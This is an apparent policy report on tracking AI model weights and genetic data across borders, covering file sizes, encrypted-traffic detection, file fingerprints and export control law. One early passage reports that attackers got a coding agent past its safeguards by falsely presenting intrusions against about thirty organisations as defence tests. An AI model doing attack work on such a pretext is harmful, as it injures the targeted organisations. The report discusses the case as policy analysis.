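# Feasibility of international tracking regimes for AI models and genetic data

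## What would a tracking regime have to do?

Under an international tracking regime, states follow a sensitive item across borders and record who holds it. In the familiar case of nuclear material, states declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site. Governments now also regard AI models and genetic datasets as strategic, and some officials and researchers would like to track them too.

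AI models and genetic data are both computer files, so inspectors cannot detect a transfer by counting what remains in storage, as they can with drums of uranium. A file sent abroad also stays where it was, and the recipient can pass on further copies at almost no cost.

### An AI model as a file

A large AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long chain of arithmetic. The numbers that govern the arithmetic are the model's weights. The model acquires them in training, from a great many examples, as explained by the NTIA, the telecommunications and internet agency in the US Commerce Department. The model's architecture specifies how the weights combine. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model without the training data. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3,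 which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights.

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. The report describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, code and training data are all freely available. The distinction that matters most for tracking is whether the weights leave the developer.

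Outsiders get hosted access to a closed model, which means they use it over the internet without receiving the weights. They can reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it a little further for their own purposes, without handing over the weights. Every request goes through machines run by the developer or its cloud supplier, so the developer can keep a record, refuse a request or close an account.

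An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because their developers withhold the training code and data or attach conditions to the licence. The difference matters more to programmers than to a tracking regime, because the weights are what produce the model's output.

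A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw them or see what users do with them. The NTIA notes that the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls the distribution. Users also fine-tune the models they download, merge them with other models, remove some of their weights (pruning) or store the weights as less precise numbers to save space (quantization). Each of these changes produces a file that differs from the original but may perform much the same tasks.

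Weights can also spread through theft. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have their own copy, as users of open-weight models do, and probably of a better model, because the most capable models in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have consistently been closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

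### The forms of genetic data

A sequencing machine outputs a person's genome as many short fragments, called raw reads. Software then aligns each read with a reference genome, a standard human sequence, and another program lists the places where the person differs from it. *Sequencing data formats*, a set of University of Washington teaching slides, describes these steps and their file types. Aligned reads are stored in SAM, BAM or CRAM files and variant lists in VCF files, which are followed by a filtered list with doubtful variants removed. *Data file formats*, from the International Genome Sample Resource (IGSR), explains that a CRAM file takes up less space than a BAM file because its compression relies on the reference. A VCF file can record anything from a change of one DNA letter to a large insertion or deletion. One person's genome may therefore be stored in several very different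 files at once.

Legal definitions of human genomic data have to cover all of these. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a US Department of Justice rule in force since April 2025, applies the term to data representing all or any part of the genetic instructions in a human cell, including the result of a single genetic test. The rule also covers epigenomic data (chemical marks on the DNA), transcriptomic data (the RNA copies that cells make from it) and proteomic data (the proteins that result). It excludes pathogen data within human datasets and anything already available through unrestricted public repositories.

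Pathogen data needs to be sorted differently because the danger depends on what a sequence does, not whose it is. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers based on what an AI model could learn from the data. The vast majority of biological data falls in the lowest tier and would stay open to all. Plain genome and protein sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells come next. Sequences with functional annotation (notes on what a stretch or mutation does) rank higher, as do laboratory assays, for example of how tightly a viral protein binds to human tissue. The top tier holds data on variants that spread faster, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than the known wild types, in virus families that could cause a human pandemic. The scheme assumes that a model can learn little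 about such traits from sequence alone, which its designers admit may be wrong. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without any functional data.

Most other non-human sequences come from plants, animals and harmless microbes. Treaty negotiators use the term "digital sequence information" for sequence data from organisms, as distinct from the physical samples.

### Why governments want to follow them

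Cyber attack is currently the most concrete reason to track AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that the American developer Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators falsely presented the attacks to Anthropic's coding agent as a test of defences, and the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic noticed the attackers because they were using its hosted service, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model in this way when it runs on an attacker's own machines.

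In July 2026, British and American government testers tried to measure how much such a model could do. They had Kimi K3 try to cross a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so the comparison measures ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

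The military case is broader and vaguer. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that AI offers a cheap way to improve unsophisticated weapons and so might narrow the gap between rich and poor armies. A model that has learned virology may also help someone misuse that knowledge, and the user of an open-weight model can remove its refusals. Finally, a rival who obtains a model's weights avoids the cost of training it.

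Some governments want models to move across borders. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, lists as a benefit that states can run such models locally on health or security data too sensitive to share. Woodward and Rogoyski see open weights as a partial hedge for countries without a leading developer. Those countries learned from a US order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models that they can lose hosted access without notice.

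The official reasons for tracking human DNA differ somewhat from the better-supported ones. The Department of Justice fears that hostile states will use Americans' data for espionage and blackmail, to profile officials and soldiers, and to intimidate dissidents, and that AI will make the data easier to sift. But it gives these reasons for six kinds of personal data together, and the incidents it describes as background involve data such as phone locations and bank records, not genomes. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2024) told the department that a genome cannot accurately predict health, emotional stability or mental capacity for most people, and that a weapon aimed at the genes of a particular person or group is impractical. The society's members depend on sharing data, so they have an interest in making this argument. Still, Yang (2025), in *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition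 Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies*, reports that experts regard genetic weapons as a distant prospect at best, and takes the American concern to be mainly economic: large genomic datasets, combined with AI, could give China a lead in medicine.

China came to a similar view much earlier. In the mid-1990s American teams went there to collect samples in their search for disease genes, and in 1997 the geneticist Tan Jiazhen wrote to President Jiang Zemin asking him to protect the country's genetic resources. The first rules followed a year later. Commercial advantage seems to explain both countries' policies better than concern about gene-targeted weapons does.

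Privacy law protects individuals, so a leak of someone's genetic data to a neighbour matters as well as a leak to a rival power. European and British law treats genetic data as personal data that gives "unique information about the physiology or the health" of a person. *Defining genomics*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes this definition.

The fear of biological weapons properly applies to pathogen data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data "where no one can track who downloads it". Pannu, Bloomfield and their colleagues would lift the restrictions on data on any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak, when rapid sharing saves lives.

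Countries of origin want to know where genetic sequences go so that they can be paid, not necessarily so that they can stop the sequences from spreading. One aim of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity is that these countries receive a fair share of the benefits when others exploit their genetic resources. But a company that can read a plant's or microbe's sequence in a public database may never need to ask for a sample. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a parallel with the shared pool of data on which developers train AI models.

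### Tracking, control and verification

Suppose a laboratory holds a restricted virus dataset. Tracking means knowing where the dataset and its copies are. Control means deciding who may have them. Verification means another government can check whether the laboratory's government is keeping its promises about tracking and control.

Full track and trace follows an item from its source through each holder to its final use. For data, the basic tool is an audit log, which records who opened or changed a file, when and how, with a cryptographic signature to protect against tampering. A log does not restrict access by itself, since a database could record every visitor without turning any away. Control without tracking is also common. For example, US health agencies set conditions on the use of human genomic data, but the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that they may be missing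 violations that researchers do not report.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as any means by which one party to an agreement can become more confident that another is complying, usually by revealing violations. It distinguishes this from enforcement, which is the response to a violation once found. The paper assumes the adversary is a well-resourced state trying to cheat, a harder case than a careless laboratory or a smuggler. Verification does not always require tracking the item itself. One proposal in the paper is to keep a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitor the data centre.

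The closest existing legal tool is export control, which requires permission to send listed items, or items for listed uses or users, abroad. According to Cremean, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military or similar uses, and gives each entry a classification number. Under end-user and end-use controls, an unlisted item of American origin can still need permission if the buyer or the purpose is suspect. Permission is given as a licence. The Department of Justice's genomic data rule works in much the same way, with general licences for classes of transactions and specific licences for named parties. An alleged violator of that rule gets a notice and has 30 days to answer before the department decides on a civil fine. The department's programme page, *Data Security*, calls the result "effectively export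 controls". Intangible transfers, those without a physical shipment, raise separate questions under such laws.

### Five tests

Before the Commerce Department controls an emerging technology, it has to consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect development at home, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. The last of these is the relevant question for a tracking regime, and it has five parts.

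1. Can states define the item? An exporter has to be able to tell from the text of a rule whether a file on its server falls under it. A rule that names one set of weights must settle whether a fine-tuned or quantized version is still the same model. A rule on pathogen data that turns on what an AI system might learn from it needs translating into something a laboratory can apply, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask for technical documents to do exactly that.

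2. Can anyone detect a transfer? Somebody must be placed to notice the file leaving or arriving, whether the holder, a network operator, a hosting platform or a government. Among the signs that Bloomfield and colleagues would have data providers watch for are a sudden surge in downloads, a login from an unexpected country, and suspicious copying in the week before a researcher leaves a job.

3. Can an investigator attribute a copy? A provenance test asks whether one model or dataset derives from another. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes watermarks that a developer embeds in the weights, and methods for inferring that one model is a fine-tuned version of another. The keeper of a DNA dataset could mark it by swapping codons, the three-letter words of the genetic code, for synonyms that specify the same protein. A useful mark has to survive editing.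 It must also be hard to forge, or a third party could plant it to incriminate someone else.

4. Can anyone make the holder respond? The response might be to delete the copy, stop using it, pay for it or admit an inspector. The provider of a closed model can shut an account. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which hinders casual users but not those who have already saved it. A government can fine a company on its own territory, whereas a foreign ministry that holds a copy is a matter for diplomacy or sanctions.

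5. Will enough states take part? The number depends on where the items come from and where copies can find a home. Woodward and Rogoyski put about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems in two countries, the United States and China, so an agreement on new models could begin with very few signatures. Genetic data originates wherever there are patients, farms, forests and a sequencing machine, and many of the governments concerned would want payment or access in return for joining.

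## Why are digital transfers hard to detect?

A government that wanted to catch an AI model or a genetic dataset leaving the country would probably start by tapping the network cables that cross its borders, or ordering internet providers to do so. It would mostly learn who sent how much data to whom, which is seldom enough to tell a controlled file from a backup or a film archive.

### How big the files are

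Kimi K3 is a good example because its developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the details. The model's information page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits for each weight. The weights should therefore take up 1.4 terabytes, but the files on Hugging Face take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Much of the difference arises because MXFP4 also stores a shared scale for each block of 32 weights. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) gives the total as 4.25 bits per weight, which makes about 1.49 terabytes for Kimi K3. The rest is probably parts of the model that Moonshot AI keeps at higher precision.

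A 10-gigabit-per-second connection transfers 1.56 terabytes in about 21 minutes, compared with about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second.

Genetic files vary much more in size. The human genome has about three billion letters, and laboratories commonly read each stretch about thirty times to catch errors, producing some 90 billion letters per person. Raw-read files use one character for each letter and another for how reliable the reading is, so by a rough estimate one person's reads take up 180 gigabytes before compression, which usually removes more than half. A variant list is far smaller because it records only the places where a person differs from the reference genome. A typical person has four to five million of these, and at about 100 characters a line the list takes up roughly half a gigabyte.

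The US rule on genomic data starts to apply at roughly 100 people. The variant lists for that many people total about 50 gigabytes and fit on a fingernail-sized memory card. Their uncompressed raw reads would fill a large hard drive.

| Files | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 terabytes | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| Raw reads of 100 people, uncompressed | about 18 terabytes | 40 hours | 4 hours |
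| Variant lists of 100 people, uncompressed | about 50 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |

These volumes are small beside ordinary traffic. Steam, an online shop for video games, delivers about 190,000 gigabytes a minute, or the equivalent of Kimi K3 every half second, according to PC Gamer's *Valve says Steam users downloaded 100 exabytes of games in 2025*. The world's international internet links have a total capacity of 2,259 terabits a second, according to TeleGeography's *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*. A transfer at 10 gigabits a second uses less than one part in 200,000 of that capacity.

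Traffic totals make detection look somewhat harder than it is, because an investigator compares individual transfers. Kimi K3 is much larger than a single game, and a household that received 1.56 terabytes in an afternoon would stand out. A university or a film studio would stand out much less. The variant lists of 100 people are smaller than many games, so nobody would notice the transfer from its size, even in a household.

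### What an observer on the network sees

A file crosses the network in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes, so Kimi K3 travels as roughly a billion packets. Each packet has a header, which carries the addresses, and a payload, which carries a piece of the file. *ProtoTab* (Huang, Li and Yang, 2026) describes an observer who captures packets at an internet provider but has no decryption keys and no access to the machines at either end. An authority with a tap is in the same position.

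Inspectors could once read the data being transferred, but encryption now hides nearly all of it. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, found that 95.1 per cent of the web requests it handled in the third quarter of 2026 were encrypted. The share was 98.9 per cent for requests from people rather than automated programs.

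TLS 1.3, the current version of the standard web encryption, hides everything about a piece of encrypted data except its length (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi et al., 2025, *SoK*). It also produces different encrypted bytes each time, even from the same file, so an authority with a copy of stolen model weights could not recognise them in transit by comparing its copy with the encrypted traffic.

Encryption leaves packet headers readable, so an observer can see the network addresses of both ends. The observer can also record the number, size, direction and timing of the packets. The website's name is often visible too, because the user's computer sends it unencrypted while setting up the encrypted connection. Network providers rely on these names to sort traffic, according to *One task to rule them all* (2025).

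The site's name may not stay visible to observers. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard that encrypts the name as well. When a site uses it, an observer can see which service provider the user has reached but not which of the provider's many sites. Rescorla and colleagues note that the standard does not hide the server's network address, and that a separate unencrypted lookup of the site's name can still reveal it. A site with its own address therefore remains easy to identify.

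Researchers have tried to extract more information from the sizes and timing of encrypted traffic by training software to recognise patterns in them. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites work that identified the website a user was visiting with 91 to 95 per cent accuracy in closed tests, where the software chooses from a fixed list of sites. On Tor, a network that people use to hide which sites they visit, one program told 95 sites apart with 97 per cent accuracy using only the direction of the packets.

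Other results are less solid than they seem. Wickramasinghe and colleagues checked the datasets that researchers use to train and test such software, and found that 98.9 per cent of the sessions in one popular collection and 94.7 per cent in another had no encryption. Some programs had also learned accidental features of a session, such as counters that start at a random number, which don't help with new traffic. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy drops by more than 20 percentage points when researchers remove such flaws. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026), which deals with the traffic that hackers use to control infected machines, also warns that detectors often do well in the laboratory and poorly on real networks.

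The pattern in the packets is still informative. ProtoTab, the system that Huang and colleagues built with those flaws removed, scored 89.3 out of 100 on a test with 41 websites and 83.8 on one with 120, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. But recognising a file is a different task. Each website loads its own mixture of text, pictures and scripts, which gives the software a distinctive pattern to learn. A bulk download is mostly a long run of full packets whatever the file contains, so model weights probably look much like any other large file.

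### Traffic that never passes the tap

A government can see a data transfer only where it crosses the country's own networks. If a company lawfully sends a dataset to a partner abroad and the partner passes it on to a third country, the second transfer takes place entirely on foreign cables. The first government would need help from the partner's government to learn of it, and that government might see nothing wrong with the transfer.

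Much international traffic also runs inside the networks of a few large companies. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* reports that content and cloud providers accounted for 75 per cent of international capacity in use in 2025. Many of these providers connect their data centres with private links that bypass the public internet. When a customer copies a file between cloud data centres in different countries, an outside observer sees at most an encrypted stream carrying many customers' data between two of the company's buildings. The cloud company can see the copy in its records, so an authority would do better to ask the company than to tap the cable.

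Some transfers do not use a network. A pocket-sized drive can hold all of Kimi K3. A customs officer can find the drive but cannot tell from the outside what is on it, and almost every traveller carries a laptop or phone that also stores data.

### False alarms

Unlawful transfers are presumably rare compared with lawful ones, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one unlawful transfer among a million lawful ones of similar size, and that a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it also flagged the unlawful transfer, only about 1 in 10,000 alarms would be correct.

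A detector's false-alarm rate can be far lower than 1 per cent. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* cites a trial on a real campus network, in which software looked for traffic from anonymity tools. More than 93 per cent of its alarms were correct even when other traffic outnumbered the target by 1,000 to 1. Even if the software caught every target, it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 13,000 of the other connections. At that rate, a million lawful transfers would produce about 75 false alarms, few enough for a team of investigators to look into.

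It is doubtful that anyone could build a detector this good for model weights or genomes. Anonymity tools handle traffic in distinctive ways that a detector can recognise, whereas a model download uses the same ordinary web connections as other traffic. Investigators also could not check an alarm by opening the file, because they could not decrypt it. They would have to ask the sender or recipient about each of the 75 alarms, and most of the people they asked would have done nothing wrong.

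### Why file fingerprints fail

An authority that can read the unencrypted file, for example on a hosting platform, can use a simpler tool called a hash. This is a short string of characters that a program computes from all the bytes of a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and different files practically never do. A platform could keep a list of the hashes of controlled files and check each upload against it in moments.

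Comparing hashes reliably identifies exact copies of a file, but no others. Hash functions are designed so that changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, with no sign that the two files are related. Users often change files for ordinary reasons. For example, an outside developer made *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* by re-encoding Kimi K3 at about 2.5 bits a weight, to make it cheaper to store and run. At that rate, the weights would take up about 0.9 terabytes instead of 1.56, so neither the hash nor the size would identify the file as Kimi K3.

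Changing a file of genetic data also changes its hash. A laboratory that converts its aligned reads from BAM to CRAM gets new hashes, even though the DNA is from the same people. A study also gets new hashes if it deletes the records of one participant who has withdrawn consent. An investigator therefore needs a provenance test rather than a hash to recognise a changed copy.

### Nothing goes missing

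Unlike stealing uranium, copying a file leaves nothing missing, so even a careful inventory by the owner gives the same result before and after.

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so evidence of the copy has to come from the moment of copying or from a later sighting of the copy. The holder's audit log may show that someone opened the file, or its network equipment may have recorded an unusual amount of outgoing data. If nobody kept or checked such records, the holder may never find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted no confirmed thefts of model weights, but because thefts can go unnoticed, this is weaker evidence that nothing was stolen than an inventory with nothing missing would be at a nuclear plant.

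Confirming that a copy has been deleted is just as hard. A foreign partner that has finished with a dataset can delete it and sign a statement saying so, but the owner cannot tell by counting its own copies whether the partner kept a second one.

### Where a government could look instead

Large AI models are still easier to monitor than most files. The most capable ones come from a small number of firms in two countries, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, so there are few places from which someone could steal them. Each firm can monitor its own outgoing traffic, where thefts would make up a much larger share of the transfers. If 100 very large transfers a day leave the systems that hold the weights (again an invented number), a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent raises about one false alarm a day. The firm can also open the file and check it, which an authority tapping the network cannot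 do.

Published models mostly spread through a few big platforms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Anyone who sells access to a model also has to advertise it. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, just after Moonshot AI had released the weights, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that runs such a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if its corporate group earns more than 20 million dollars in twelve months. This gives Moonshot AI a legal way to identify its larger commercial users, but not its smaller or private ones.

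Size also limits who can run the largest models. Even at 0.9 terabytes, Kimi K3 is far too big for an ordinary computer. But Gomes describes how free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run smaller, compressed models on consumer machines, where no cloud company can monitor them.

Gomes also argues that a single country's restrictions would do little to contain open-weight models and could push their users towards channels that are harder to monitor. His evidence comes mostly from other areas, such as the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. American prosecutors broke up that smuggling network, but chips are physical goods with a paper trail. A model file leaves investigators less to follow, so the chip case may understate how hard it is to detect model transfers.

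Genetic data offers fewer chances to detect a transfer than AI models do. Raw reads from a large study are bulky enough to notice, and a national biobank could monitor outgoing data much as an AI developer can. But any hospital or company with a sequencing machine can produce human genomic data, and a list of one person's variants is about the size of a short video.

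## How do export controls deal with intangible transfers?

Because border checks reveal little about files, export control law relies on the sender. A company sending software abroad must check whether it is on a control list, apply for a licence if it is, and keep records that officials can inspect later. A company that emails a controlled design abroad without a licence breaks the law when it sends the email, whether or not anyone notices.

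Customs officers can enforce export controls on a machine tool by opening the crate, but they have no equivalent check on a file sent electronically, so compliance depends on how many senders know the rules and what happens to those who ignore them.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee that tried to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Its 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. By then, Western governments wanted to ease Russia's access to the world market in high technology. Russia joined the new arrangement, which started in 1996 with 33 states and now has 42. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, describes its control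 lists as a public good that any country may use.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an informal group, not a treaty organisation. Its members agree on lists of military and dual-use items, then write the lists into their own laws and make their own licensing decisions. They also tell one another when they refuse a licence to export a dual-use item to a non-member. *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) counts at least 22 states outside both Wassenaar and the EU that apply the Wassenaar list or the EU's version of it, including Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

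China is not a member. It applied in the 2000s, but the members had doubts about its record on weapons proliferation, and China lost interest as the application stalled. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggest that the members could now reconsider the application.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) recommends that states define in law what counts as an intangible export, whether spoken or electronic, and when it takes place. It also recommends keeping public-domain information and basic scientific research exempt from controls. Companies, universities and individuals should keep records of the controlled technology they transfer, with the dates and the end user of each licensed transfer. Officials should check these records regularly, train investigators and penalise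 violations.

The guidance recommends surveillance only of people the authorities already suspect. Its record-keeping also works best for exporters who comply, since one who never applied for a licence is unlikely to have filed a proper record of the transfer.

### Russia's veto

Wassenaar changes its lists by consensus, so a single member can block a new entry. Bromley and Maletta report that Russia has used this power repeatedly and that several major proposals have failed since 2022. Members still agree on smaller changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but does not mention AI. The members are due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026.

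Wassenaar's other members cannot easily expel Russia, because Russia would have to vote for its own removal, as WorldECR (2024) points out. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states and the EU now separately control items that Wassenaar's members discussed but could not agree on, including quantum computers, semiconductor technology and 3D printing. The United States introduced a framework for such parallel controls in September 2024, and CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* treats these controls as an early step towards a new regime without Russia.

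These states have shown that they can act without unanimity, but companies then face lists that differ from country to country, and controls aimed at particular rivals look less like common security rules. American support for the old system has also weakened. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. For AI models, Russia's veto is probably a smaller obstacle than China's absence, because China has leading developers and Russia does not.

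### Export, release and deemed export

American law treats intangible transfers as exports. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the official text from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner". This covers emails sent abroad and downloads from American servers to other countries, as well as laptops that travellers carry out of the country.

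Items of American origin remain subject to US export controls after they leave the country. If a German company forwards American software to a customer in a third country, the transfer is a "reexport" and may need a US licence. The rule covers copies that travel entirely over foreign networks, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can enforce it only if it learns that the German company sent the file.

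A release is an act that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. It can happen when the person inspects an item, reads a message or takes part in a conversation. A release inside the United States is a deemed export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled source code to a colleague from China on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, although no file has moved. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status.

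Seeing an item counts as a release only if the item reveals something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, BIS took this view when it revised the definition in 2016. The bureau said that seeing an item briefly was not necessarily a release, and that potential access was not a release.

The deemed-export rule does not cover object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which it can run. The engineer in Texas may therefore give the Chinese colleague a copy of the compiled program without making a deemed export, but sending the same copy to China would still be an export.

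Model weights don't clearly belong to either category. Like object code, they are long strings of numbers that a computer can run but people can't read directly. The Harvard Law Review essay nonetheless considers that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, because whoever has them effectively has the model. If a court instead treated weights like object code, a developer could give them to a foreign employee in California without making a deemed export. Whether a customer with only hosted access receives an export is a separate dispute.

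Universities have the most to lose from a broad deemed-export rule. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) argues that if BIS controlled a wide range of advanced AI, universities would have to cut back their research or keep separate laboratories for students with the right citizenship, which most could not manage. It cites a 2021 report in which foreign nationals made up 74 per cent of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering and 72 per cent in computer and information sciences.

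An exemption for fundamental research weakens this argument but does not defeat it. Technology that results from research is not controlled if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. The exemption does not cover controlled technology that others give them for the research. A professor could therefore publish a study of a closed model's weights but still need a licence before letting a foreign student work with the weights. Another exception covers releases by universities to their full-time regular employees, which presumably excludes most graduate students.

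### Published and encrypted files

American export controls exclude "published" material, meaning unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. This includes material available in open libraries, at conferences anyone may attend and on public websites, as well as manuscripts and computer-readable datasets that researchers submit to journals for publication.

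Under the exclusion, a developer might need a licence to send a controlled model to one customer in China, yet be free to publish it for everyone, including that customer. One reason for the exclusion is that a licence achieves little once anyone can download the file. The Harvard Law Review essay also links the exclusion to the American constitution's protection of free speech.

BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. It could presumably try the same with particular model weights or pathogen data, but this would come too late for copies people had already downloaded.

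Whether the exclusion applies depends largely on the words "without restrictions". A genetic database open to everyone would normally qualify, but one that vets its users and forbids them to share the data probably would not, so its data could still be controlled. Open-weight licences raise a similar question when they limit who may redistribute the model.

Encrypted files have a separate carve-out. Under section 734.18 of the American rules, sending or storing technology or software abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions:

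- The material is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the file in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China and Russia.

The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so an American company may keep an encrypted backup of its software on a server in Ireland without exporting anything. This rule does not apply if the cloud provider holds the key. Access to the encrypted file alone does not count as a release.

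The law controls the key rather than the encrypted file. Anyone who passes on a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release controlled technology or software, needs the same permission as for sending the technology itself. This makes sense legally because an encrypted file is useless without its key. It also makes inspecting cables even less useful, since terabytes of encrypted model weights could lawfully leave the country and the key could be read out over the telephone.

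### Which models and datasets are on the lists?

The rules on release matter only if the item is controlled. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains that an AI model can count as "software" or "technology". Software is controlled if a control list names it or if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach its listed performance.

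A model trained to guide a missile could meet these tests, but a general-purpose model usually would not, even if an army found it useful. Brockmann suggests looking at how developers made the model. Basic learning algorithms have too many uses, whereas data selected and labelled for one military task shows a clearer purpose. Many arms manufacturers commission their own training data, which makes classification easier. But Brockmann accepts that states could not control all widely useful models and datasets without seriously disrupting trade and AI development. The models that worry governments most are therefore among the hardest to control under the general tests, and controlling them would require new list entries or rules about particular users.

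Human genomic data fits export controls even less well. Wassenaar defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and the American rules do not cover information outside their definition of technology. A patient's genome is hardly information needed to make or use a product, which may help explain why the Department of Justice wrote a separate rule for such data.

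Pathogen data comes closer to falling under export controls, because end-use (or "catch-all") controls apply to unlisted items destined for biological weapons. These could cover a virus dataset if the authorities or the sender knew it was meant for that purpose, but a buyer would have strong reason to hide this.

### The EU and Britain

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) covers exports, brokering, technical assistance and transit. Its control list combines the Wassenaar list with those of the three other international regimes, which cover nuclear technology, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. The regulation is directly binding in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences and interpret the list differently. Unlike Wassenaar members, EU states share information on all the dual-use licences they approve as well as those they refuse.

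The regulation has no general deemed-export rule. Showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague in Munich is normally not an export, but emailing it to the colleague's home country is.

Bromley and Brockmann report that states also disagree about who the exporter is when a file passes through a cloud server, which step requires the licence, and whether someone who uses software remotely, without downloading it, has received an export. A company with offices in several countries may therefore face different requirements for the same upload.

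Britain still bases its dual-use list on an older EU regulation, so the two systems have much in common, but Britain and the EU member states have had different experiences with catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items. Article 5 of the current EU regulation covers unlisted surveillance tools that may be intended for repression or serious violations of human rights. Bromley and Brockmann found no reports that any member state had used it since its introduction, or that any company had notified a government under it. In 2022 Britain widened a control on unlisted items for the armed forces, police and intelligence services of embargoed countries, and added China to the list of those countries. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used this control to catch several kinds of surveillance technology.

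The British version is probably easier to apply because it depends mainly on who the user is. Under Article 5, an authority must establish that the tool fits a technical definition and judge what the buyer may do with it. A user-based control might suit AI models for the same reason, if the exporter knows who its real customer is.

### How violations come to light

Brockmann notes that export authorities see much less of intangible transfers than of physical ones, and so have to rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics. An auditor might compare a company's server logs with its licences. If the logs show that someone abroad downloaded a controlled program and the company had no licence for that country, the auditor can investigate and ask the company to explain. The explanation may be innocent, such as an employee who was travelling.

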